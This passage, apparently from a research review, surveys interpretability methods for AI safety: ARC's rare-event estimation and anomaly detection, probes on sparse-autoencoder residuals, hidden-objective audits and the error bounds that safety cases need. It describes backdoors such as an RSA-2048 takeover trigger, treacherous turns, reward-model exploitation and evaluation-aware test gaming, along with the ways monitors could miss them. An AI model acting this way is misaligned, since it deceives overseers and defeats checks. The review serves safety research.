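None of these methods uses a detailed explanation of the network. ARC gives a simple example of what such an explanation could add. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if all three of its conditions hold, and an explanation shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a million runs for each condition, or 3 million in total, could be enough to estimate the three probabilities.

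Three million runs is a minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs. With 100 million runs for each condition, the typical error for each would be about 10%, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. ARC hopes to do better by explaining the conditions. Under its matching sampling principle, ARC expects only to equal sampling in general, so large gains like this one depend on structure.

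Estimates of rare behaviour can be far too low if they wrongly assume that the properties that trigger it are independent. In *Low Probability Estimation*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines an AI system that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples, multiplying the three probabilities gives 8 in a trillion. But if a tenth of the extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the true probability is 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. This correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect explanation of the network might not include it.

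ARC replies that an explanation only has to contain what the model has learned, including the correlation if the model has learned it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the estimates less useful for ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably hasn't learned how often users will trigger it. He also calls Wu and Hilton's experiment a negative result for ARC's approach, since QLD, which relies on assumed independence, performed worse than importance sampling. The later scores make that verdict less clear. His broader doubt remains, because nobody has a method for estimating, for example, how often ChatGPT would end its reply to ten random words with a death threat.

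A deliberate trigger can make estimation useless. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. *Low Probability Estimation* describes an AI system that behaves well until it sees those factors, which it would treat as the signal for a takeover. Any test distribution we can build today gives the correct factors an astronomically low probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behaviour would therefore be close to zero, and training the system to lower it would have no noticeable effect. More generally, networks can in theory contain backdoors that no efficient test can find.

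The probability of an event can sometimes be easy to estimate even when the event is hard to trigger. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would fail. Someone who recognises the hash function can still treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that code at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

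### Whether the explanation would include the rare behaviour

Knowledge of structure helps only if the explanation contains the relevant part, and an explanation fitted to average behaviour can omit rare behaviour with little effect on its score. Suppose a rule for the one-in-ten-million failure takes 50 bits to state and saves 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, each time it applies. Over a million tokens, the expected saving is 1.4 bits, so leaving the rule out gives a shorter total description. Over a billion tokens, the rule applies about 100 times and saves 1,440 bits, so it is worth including. If the trigger never appears in the data, the rule saves nothing, however large the dataset is.

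Matolcsi calls the wider problem capacity allocation. It is one of the main objections in his posts about ARC. ARC itself recommends those posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. ARC's explaining algorithm would have limited compute and would start with whatever improves its score most easily. If a model behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power, the algorithm might run out of compute before explaining that motive, because the motive adds little to the model's performance.

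Rewarding the algorithm for finding deeper causes could also waste the budget on work that has nothing to do with safety. For example, a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. To explain both facts by a common cause, the algorithm would have to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and there could be endless work of this kind.

ARC has replied in several ways. Early on, it suggested copying how training allocates a network's capacity. Gradient descent determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives by lowering the loss, without a separate rule. A suitable loss might do the same for explanations. The objection is that gradient descent only has to capture what improves performance, while the explanation also has to capture scheming that doesn't.

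Another suggestion assumes a trusted but slow system that can reliably recognise catastrophic actions. One could attach this detector to the network and look for an explanation of why the combination almost never outputs "catastrophic". A rare behaviour would then be the main thing to explain instead of a negligible part of an average. Matolcsi replies that ARC had no actual plan for tracing importance back through the detector to the relevant parts of the network.

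By 2026, ARC no longer expected to need capacity allocation for the network itself. It wants one explanation that covers all the structure training has produced, rather than explanations of selected behaviours, and it leaves unstructured details to the estimator. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the training data to include, and its answer is to include everything needed to predict the network's loss.

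This plan would meet the objection if it worked, because the explanation would include structure that hardly affects the average. But it requires much more than the earlier plans did, and ARC cannot yet explain the accuracy of a trained network with 432 parameters. ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, gives it about a 10% chance in *Returning to ARC* of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach fails. Matolcsi puts the chance of success near zero.

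### Flagging unexplained outputs at run time

An explanation can also be useful while the network is running, even if nobody has estimated how often it fails. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when the explanation does not account for the network's output on it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi presents this and low-probability estimation as ARC's two ways to make the idea of a good enough explanation concrete. An explanation is good enough if it can be used for these tasks.

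The standard example, from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault. A network predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show. Its users want to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault or someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The network makes the same prediction in both cases, but for different reasons.

A simplified version of the check has three steps.

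1. On a large and varied set of trusted cases, explain why the network predicts that the cameras will show a diamond.
2. On each new input, work out what that explanation alone would predict.
3. If the network still predicts a diamond but the explanation does not, flag the input before anyone acts on the prediction.

Suppose the network predicts a diamond when an internal score exceeds 3. In the trusted cases, features for the diamond's position and the locked door contribute about 5, and everything else contributes close to zero. On a new input, those features contribute 0.5 and the unexplained parts contribute 4.5. The score is still 5, so a test of the output would not detect the change. The explanation alone gives 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the check flags the input.

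This approach has two advantages over testing in advance. It examines each input separately, so ordinary inputs cannot dilute a large error. It also doesn't require users to know what the bad behaviour looks like. Filan (2023) treats the second advantage as the main one in the introduction to his interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu. He hopes such a check could warn of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system that has behaved well suddenly acts against its users.

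False alarms are the most obvious difficulty. If a real failure occurs once in ten million inputs and the check flags one ordinary input in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real failure. The quantiles from the circuit tests show that a threshold of 10 on the KL divergence would flag more than one in a thousand of the prompt pairs for the IOI circuit. To catch a rare error of 10 nats without many false alarms, users need an explanation whose ordinary errors almost never come close to that size. The check would also flag harmless inputs that are new in ways the trusted cases did not cover.

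Missed failures are harder to notice. If a model behaved well in the trusted cases because it was pretending, a correct explanation of those cases would include the pretence. The same explanation might also account for a later betrayal, which would then raise no alarm unless someone had already recognised the motive. An explanation can also be too broad. "A competent system is trying to keep a diamond on camera" accounts equally well for guarding the vault and tampering with the cameras, so a check that used it would flag neither.

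## Searching the residual for safety-relevant information

Even on ordinary inputs, an SAE's residual may contain information that matters for safety, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Researchers can look for this information directly because the residual is a vector like any other. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations.

### A test for the residual

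Let r be the residual, so that x = x̂ + r. A full test has seven steps.

1. Collect labelled prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and length. Keep some aside for testing, along with a second test set from another source.
2. Record the activation x at one layer and token, then compute x̂ and r.
3. Train the same kind of linear probe on each of the three vectors.
4. Apply the probe trained on x, unchanged, to x̂.
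5. Repeat step 3 with shuffled labels, which should reduce accuracy on the test prompts to chance.
6. Remove the residual by splicing in x̂. Check whether the behaviour of interest, such as refusing, changes more than it does after a typical error of the same length.
7. Swap the residuals of harmful and harmless prompts while leaving the reconstructions in place, and see whether the behaviour changes with them.

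The held-out prompts are essential because, with 400 prompts and 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

A probe can score high on the residual even when the reconstruction has lost no information. Suppose an SAE shrinks every activation by 10%, so x̂ = 0.9x and r = 0.1x. A linear probe then does equally well on x, x̂ and r, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the information a linear probe can extract from it. Real residuals overlap with the activations in more complicated ways, but the same concern applies, since Engels and colleagues could predict much of the residual from x.

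A high probe score on the reconstruction can also be misleading. Suppose a direction for harmful intent has a strength of 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the strength exceeds 3. If the SAE reduces the 5 to 0.5, a new probe trained on x̂ can still separate the prompts perfectly, but the model will stop refusing. The unchanged probe from step 4, with its threshold at 2.5, would reveal the problem because it would classify every prompt as harmless. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness, recommends reporting one fixed probe alongside the retrained ones.

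Removing the residual also damages the model in general, so a model that stops refusing may simply have become less coherent. Swapping residuals is a better test because it uses real residuals, although a swapped residual may not match its new reconstruction. The table assumes the probe on x does well.

| Probe on x̂ | Probe on r | After swapping residuals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chance | Behaviour stays the same | The dictionary has kept the information |
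| Good | Good | Behaviour stays the same | Both vectors hold the information, and the residual's copy isn't needed |
| Good | Good | Behaviour changes | The reconstruction's copy is too weak or in the wrong form for the model |
| Poor | Good | Behaviour stays the same | The dictionary has missed information that this behaviour doesn't need |
| Poor | Good | Behaviour changes | The dictionary has missed information that the model uses |
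| Poor | Chance | Either | The information may only be readable from the two vectors together |

The result in the last row can occur when errors cancel. If the reconstruction holds a signal plus a lot of noise, and the residual holds the same noise with the opposite sign, neither vector reveals much alone, but their sum is the clean signal.

If swapping the residual at one token leaves behaviour the same, the model may still have used the information. Other tokens may hold copies of it, so a thorough test would swap residuals at several tokens at once.

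### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined one dataset in which a single SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

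Probes for deception have a similar problem. If a model answers honestly throughout the training data, "this statement is true" and "the model is about to answer True" have the same label on every example, so a probe may learn either one. A probe that learns the second may be right only 5% of the time when the model lies. Reversing that probe's answers would make it right 95% of the time, so the model still encodes whether the statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive examples where labels are available.

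Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information is present. For example, a model might represent that a request is about explosives so that it can choose relevant vocabulary, while its decision to refuse depends on something else. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes this point about probes for toxicity, truthfulness and deception, and proposes tracing the features that produce what the probe detects.

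*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests for this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers to factual questions. It ranks the 16,384 features of an SAE once by how closely they align with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer depends on them, as estimated from gradients. In one analysis, it builds the rankings from half of 1,600 statements and uses the other half to measure the effect of ablating features. The gradient-based ranking had almost no correlation (0.07) with the features' average activation. This suggests that how active a feature is tells us little about its importance for the answer, and the same may be true of whatever the SAE leaves out.

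### Dictionary features compared with ordinary probes

Most published comparisons test a dictionary's features, not its residual. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on SAE features with ordinary linear probes on the activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar test prompts, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new kinds. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

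Kantamneni and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods, so in most tests they picked the best method on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the results on test data.

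| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results overall |
| As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| One class as rare as 5% | No meaningful improvement |
| Up to half the training labels randomly flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Test inputs from a different distribution (8 tasks) | SAE probes often did worse |

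When labels were flipped or the distribution changed, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

A feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A safety monitor built on a feature for harmful requests could likewise work only in the language used to test it.

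Comparing SAE probes with weak ordinary probes can also make SAEs look much more useful than they are. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token, this rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too, through a learned weighting.

These results are weaker evidence about the residual than they may seem. A probe with 128 features ignores all the others, so it can do badly even if the residual contains nothing relevant. One can separate the two causes by using the whole dictionary. If w is a probe's direction, then

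w · x̂ = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

so a linear probe on all the features can do anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. If it still does worse than a probe on x, and overfitting isn't the cause, the missing information is probably in the residual. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on all the features beat ordinary ones on safety-relevant datasets. The ordinary probes in that study read only one token, so the win may not survive a fairer comparison. It still suggests that the reconstructions kept much of the relevant information.

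SAE features can also help when training labels are wrong. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found that about a quarter of the labels differed from the majority answer of three language models. On those sentences, a classifier based on a single feature for ungrammatical text was much more accurate than an ordinary probe, even though both had trained on the faulty labels. This could help with a property like deception, which people often label wrongly. However, ordinary probes could also find the bad labels.

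### Concept frequency and missing features

A dictionary may lack a feature for a concept because the concept was too rare in its training data. The standard estimate of this effect comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. Some of their features responded to deception, power-seeking and descriptions of dangerous weapons, but Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

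The model could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. To check for a feature, Templeton and colleagues took the five most active features on a concept's name, had a model describe each one, and asked a person whether any description specifically identified the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. More common concepts were more likely to have a feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use.

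| Features in the SAE | Share not in use | Features in use | Roughly how rare a concept with an even chance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues extended this trend to estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65% of features still went unused, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. Training data would probably have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

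The number of features in use is uncertain for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as unused if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect feature for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of being counted as unused, and one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance. Some of the apparently unused features may therefore be the ones needed to find rare behaviour.

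Information about a concept can be present even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The borough count can't show whether combinations of features identify the missing boroughs, but probes on the reconstruction and the residual could.

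Later results suggest that dictionary size is only part of the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to their SAE probes, although their concepts were mostly common ones. Under the same rule, the number of features needed depends on how common a concept is in the SAE's own training data, which researchers can change. If they can find text where a concept appears once in a thousand tokens and train on it, the rule would call for only about a thousand features. They can't do this for a concept nobody has thought of or a trigger someone has kept secret.

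### Training a second dictionary on the residual

One way to find missing features is to train another dictionary on what the original leaves out. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) did this for chemistry texts, Russian web pages and United Nations debates. They kept a general-purpose SAE fixed and trained a second one, with 1,024 features, to reconstruct the first one's residual on a billion tokens from each domain. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs and uses about five more active features per token.

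The table gives the results for two models. The fifth column is the share of the original residual's variance that the second SAE removed, calculated from the third and fourth columns. The last column gives the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, before and after adding the second SAE.

| Text | Model | Explained variance before | After | Share of residual removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
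| Chemistry | Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% | 0.94 → 0.77 |
| Chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 70.2% | 34% | 1.21 → 1.00 |
| Russian | Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% | 4.72 → 2.06 |
| Russian | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 71.3% | 16% | 2.54 → 2.41 |
| UN debates | Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% | 2.46 → 2.28 |
| UN debates | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 75.6% | 27% | 2.35 → 2.24 |

For Qwen on Russian text, a small dictionary could reconstruct half of the residual, and leaving out that half had raised the loss by more than 2.6 nats. The original SAE was trained on educational web pages, which probably contained little Russian. It explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, so the usual score did not indicate how badly it would do in Russian.

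The improvement came mainly from the new data rather than from targeting the residual. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original SAE and training only those on the UN debates also raised explained variance to 77.4%, with slightly more features active. Retraining the whole SAE raised it to 85.0%, so about half of the original residual on this text was due to the dictionary's training. But retraining reduced explained variance on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%, whereas adding a second SAE barely changed it.

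A second dictionary might also relearn features that the original already has, because shrinkage leaves weaker copies of them in the residual. Koriagin and colleagues compared feature directions and found that the second SAE's features overlapped less with the original's than the new features from the other methods did. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a series of SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones left over.

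None of the three domains concerns safety. *SAFER* (2025) studies reward models, which score language models' answers during training. Because safety-specific text is scarce, it trains an SAE on general text before fine-tuning it on a small safety dataset. If fine-tuning adds a useful feature, the general dictionary lacked it, but if no useful feature appears, the dataset may have been too small.

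Two other results support the view that large residuals often come from weak dictionaries. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used controlled experiments to test whether an SAE fails because its encoder picks the wrong features or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input barely helped, so the wrong directions were the main problem. A classical dictionary-learning method did no better with 5,000 features, where its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the correct ones.

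The other result is theoretical. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions on the features in an optimal dictionary and on those it can leave in the residual. For example, an optimal dictionary has no feature that turns on only while another is active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it. Strange features or large residuals on jailbreak prompts may therefore reflect unfamiliar text as much as anything unusual in the model.

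### Evidence from refusal and confabulation

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the residual contains safety-relevant information. It found that the residual could retain enough information to restore a suppressed behaviour. This is sufficient to reject the assumption that controlling a dictionary's features controls everything the model can use. However, the experiments used specially optimised inputs, so they don't show how often the residual affects refusals in ordinary conversations. Measuring that would require swapping residuals between ordinary prompts.

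Google DeepMind's comparison used more typical inputs but supports a weaker conclusion. Ordinary probes detected harmful intent more reliably than a few SAE features did, but the information those features missed might have been in the residual, in the other features or in both. Training the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap, so part of the gap came from a poor match between the SAE and the task.

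*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined Qwen3-1.7B with a public SAE and found several features related to refusal, including ones for hedging, official language and apologies. Only one promoted the opening word that accounted for the refusal direction's causal effect. The SAE had no feature that marked confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer, and this absence is hard to interpret.

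The gap has at least three possible explanations. The model may not represent the difference at that layer, in which case no dictionary could have such a feature. Several features may capture the difference jointly. Or the information may be in the residual, perhaps because the SAE was trained on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. Probes on x, x̂ and r would help distinguish these cases, and a second dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned model would show whether the mismatch caused the gap.

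### Audits of planted objectives

In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which property to probe for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which would explain why they can perform worse than probes and still be useful. Researchers can test this by giving a model a hidden objective and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it.

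In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. They taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit errors that this training had never rewarded. Three teams found the hidden objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which did not find it, had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data.

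This is evidence that SAE features can help expose an objective that the auditors hadn't anticipated. But the successful teams also had the training data, so their success wasn't due to SAEs alone. The objective was also probably easier to find than a naturally occurring one, because the model had learned about reward-model errors from explicit descriptions of them, and a concept that is common in training is more likely to have a feature.

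Ordinary probes can also detect some planted behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes detected artificial sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. Building such a probe requires examples or a good guess about what to look for, whereas someone browsing a dictionary might find an unfamiliar feature.

A team might identify the model's objective from one dictionary feature while the residual contains other features that determine when the model acts on that objective. Finding the objective therefore doesn't show how much relevant information the dictionary missed. Planted objectives are well suited to measuring this because the researchers who planted them can label prompts on which the model does and doesn't pursue the objective. They could then swap residuals between the two sets of prompts and see whether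 the behaviour changes.

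## Deciding how much residual a safety claim allows

How large a residual someone can accept depends on what they want to claim about the network. Safety claims come in three kinds.

| Claim | Example | What it needs from the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model notices when someone is testing it | Very little, if causal tests in the original network confirm the mechanism |
| Absence | The model has no mechanism for deceiving its users | Evidence that such a mechanism could not sit there unnoticed |
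| Rarity | The model causes a given harm in fewer than one in a million conversations | A numerical limit on how far it can change the probability of harm |

### Presence and absence

A presence claim can hold even when the residual is large. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests and acted to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They edited the original model and left everything they couldn't explain in place, so the residual doesn't undermine the finding that this awareness affected the results. The residual does make the 8% figure less certain, and it may be too low because the subtraction removed only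 part of the awareness.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would take an understanding of 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. No percentage is enough by itself, because a small mechanism can still determine what the model does. An explanation that covers 99.9% of the variance could miss a mechanism that accounts for 0.01%, since the unexplained share is ten times larger.

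One can instead measure how reliably a method finds mechanisms that someone has planted. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, and Anthropic sketched one based on this approach before it had defined ASL-4, a level on its scale of AI risk. In the sketch, hypothetical developers choose SAE features related to deception and harmful plans, then monitor them while the model is in use. They validate the features on three models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of the chosen features must activate every time these models misbehave, and switching the features off must prevent the misbehaviour.

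Three successes out of three are weak evidence. A method that detects only 37% of models with planted misalignment would still detect three in a row 5% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent models without a miss. Anthropic also notes that real misalignment might not resemble the planted kind.

The sketch also includes an argument meant to limit what the dictionary could have missed. Suppose a backdoor takes 250 training examples to plant, and a dictionary needs 50 occurrences of something to learn a feature for it. Training the dictionary on a fifth of the model's training data should then be enough. Anthropic expects naturally occurring misalignment to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the dictionary should learn features for that too. But if a feature takes 1,000 occurrences to learn, the dictionary would need four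 times as much data as the model was trained on. Anthropic considers missing features a hard problem and warns that the real numbers may make this argument impractical.

### Turning a KL divergence into a limit on harm

One can calculate the tolerance for a rarity claim. Suppose the mean KL divergence from the network to the explanation is k nats. Each possible outcome is either harmful or not, and harm has probability p under the network and q under the explanation.

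Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. In the earlier example with three tokens, treating the last two as one outcome leaves probabilities of ½ and ½ for the network and ¼ and ¾ for the explanation, which lowers the divergence from 0.25 bits to 0.21. The same rule gives

kl(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ k

where kl is the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions. When p is small but much larger than q, the middle expression is close to p × (ln(p/q) − 1).

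If k is 0.01 nats and the explanation puts the probability of harm, q, at one in a billion, the actual probability, p, could be about 8 in 10,000, which is 800,000 times higher. The natural logarithm of 800,000 is 13.6, and 0.0008 × (13.6 − 1) is about 0.01. To keep p at or below one in a million for the same q, k must be no more than 0.000001 × (ln 1,000 − 1), or about 6 millionths of a nat.

| Mean KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible p when q is one in a billion |
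|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 8 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| 0.000006 | 1 in a million |

These limits are the tightest possible given only k, because some distributions reach them. We can construct such distributions by scaling up the probabilities of the harmful outcomes in the explanation's distribution until they total p, and scaling down the others so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then exactly kl(p, q).

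The limit depends almost entirely on the residual, so predicting an even lower probability of harm hardly reduces it. With k at 0.01 nats, reducing q from one in a billion to one in a billion billion lowers the limit only from 8 to 3 in 10,000.

Current explanations are far from this standard. Of the three circuits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, the greater-than circuit had the lowest mean KL divergence, at 2.09 nats. A divergence that large would allow a p of about 12%.

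### What the calculation assumes

The calculation must use the same inputs for the network and the explanation, and k must come from inputs that the safety claim covers. This is difficult if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the model could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy when asked to compare pairs. A divergence measured on the copies might not hold for the real data.

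For longer outputs, k is the sum of the errors over all the tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows p to reach 27%. Keeping p to one in a million would require an error of about 12 billionths of a nat per token. Researchers also have to measure these errors on text that the network writes itself, because an early mistake can lead the network into contexts that ordinary text never contains.

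The safety claim also requires knowing q, or at least an upper limit on it. Showing that q is below one in a billion by running the explanation on random inputs would take about 3 billion clean tests. An explanation is useful here only if its structure allows a calculation that needs less compute. Low-probability estimation tries to find such a calculation.

Finally, k is an estimate, and it omits the error that matters if the test inputs include no triggers. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a test needs about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of including one. Running the network on that many inputs without seeing harm would already put the rate of harm below one in a million, without any explanation.

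Measuring k still has two advantages over watching for harm. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the harmful outcome, and it can detect risks spread thinly over all inputs. If every input carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful token, comparing the network's output probabilities with the explanation's shows the difference on the first input tested.

### Evidence that would allow a larger residual

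The calculation assumes the worst about the residual, so evidence about what the residual contains could justify a looser requirement. Suppose a network does harm when an internal score passes a threshold, and the explained part puts the score below that threshold by six standard deviations of the residual's contribution. If that contribution is random and follows a bell curve, the probability of harm is about one in a billion. But if a trigger can make many small errors add up in the same direction, harm could occur whenever the trigger appears. Ordinary samples come mostly from the middle of the curve, so they provide little evidence about a tail six standard deviations away.

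A stronger argument is that the residual can't affect the outcome. If the explained part always puts the score at least 5 below the threshold, and the residual can move it by at most 3, the score stays below the threshold whatever the residual's structure. Proving such a limit takes a worst-case calculation, and these calculations gave loose limits even for one-layer networks. A barrier outside the network can also limit what the residual does. If a payment system requires human approval, the residual can't send money directly, though it could still affect what the model tells the person who approves payments.

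Known structure can also increase the residual a safety claim allows. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the goal is to keep the probability of catastrophe below one in a billion. Bounding it directly would require a k of about 20 billionths of a nat. If the conditions are independent, each only needs to stay below one in a thousand, which allows about 0.006 nats per condition, or 300,000 times as much. But the conditions have to be independent in the network, not just in the explanation. The residual could contain a connection between them, so this argument depends on an absence claim.

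A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their explanation in its place and leave out any deception in the other 0.1%. The probability of harm would then be q. Nanda replied that SAE reconstructions could carry a lot unnoticed through the exact strengths of features, or through features that don't mean what people think. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense alone. Another reader estimated that existing explanations cover no more than 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they address. At present, the explanation would also perform much worse than the model, as the splicing test on GPT-4 showed.

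### How complete researchers want explanations to be

ARC's standard, the most precise, is that an explanation's total surprise should be no more than the bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour. The tolerance therefore depends on how much training shaped the network, not on how bad a failure would be, so a chess program and a model that controls a power station would have to meet the same test. ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It thinks fully explaining models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a large language model.

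Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but now considers even a nearly complete version far out of reach. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reduced their reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be or what a given error would let them conclude. The KL calculation gives the error needed for rarity claims, but the result is discouraging. The team now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presents these tasks as a way to connect the research to concrete safety goals. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed.

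On this view, interpretability is one safeguard among several. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Anthropic similarly plans to use interpretability audits as one of many largely independent safeguards for early, highly capable systems.

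An audit used alongside other safeguards should be judged by how often it misses failures that they also miss. Suppose a behavioural test and an interpretability audit each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models get past both. If they miss the same models, 10% get past both, and the audit adds nothing. An audit with a large residual can therefore be valuable if it catches dangerous models that the other tests miss.

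*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by task performance favours whatever beats simpler methods, even if it produces no understanding. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it doesn't determine how much residual to allow. For now, partial explanations can support presence claims and add a layer of defence, but no explanation of a large model comes close to what the KL calculation requires.

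### Completeness figures in system cards and safety cases

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, has a section on the model's internals. The method used there is a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activation at each token into a short description. Anthropic gives no figure in that section for how much of the activations the method captures. An AI investigator based on Claude compared the descriptions with what the model wrote, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

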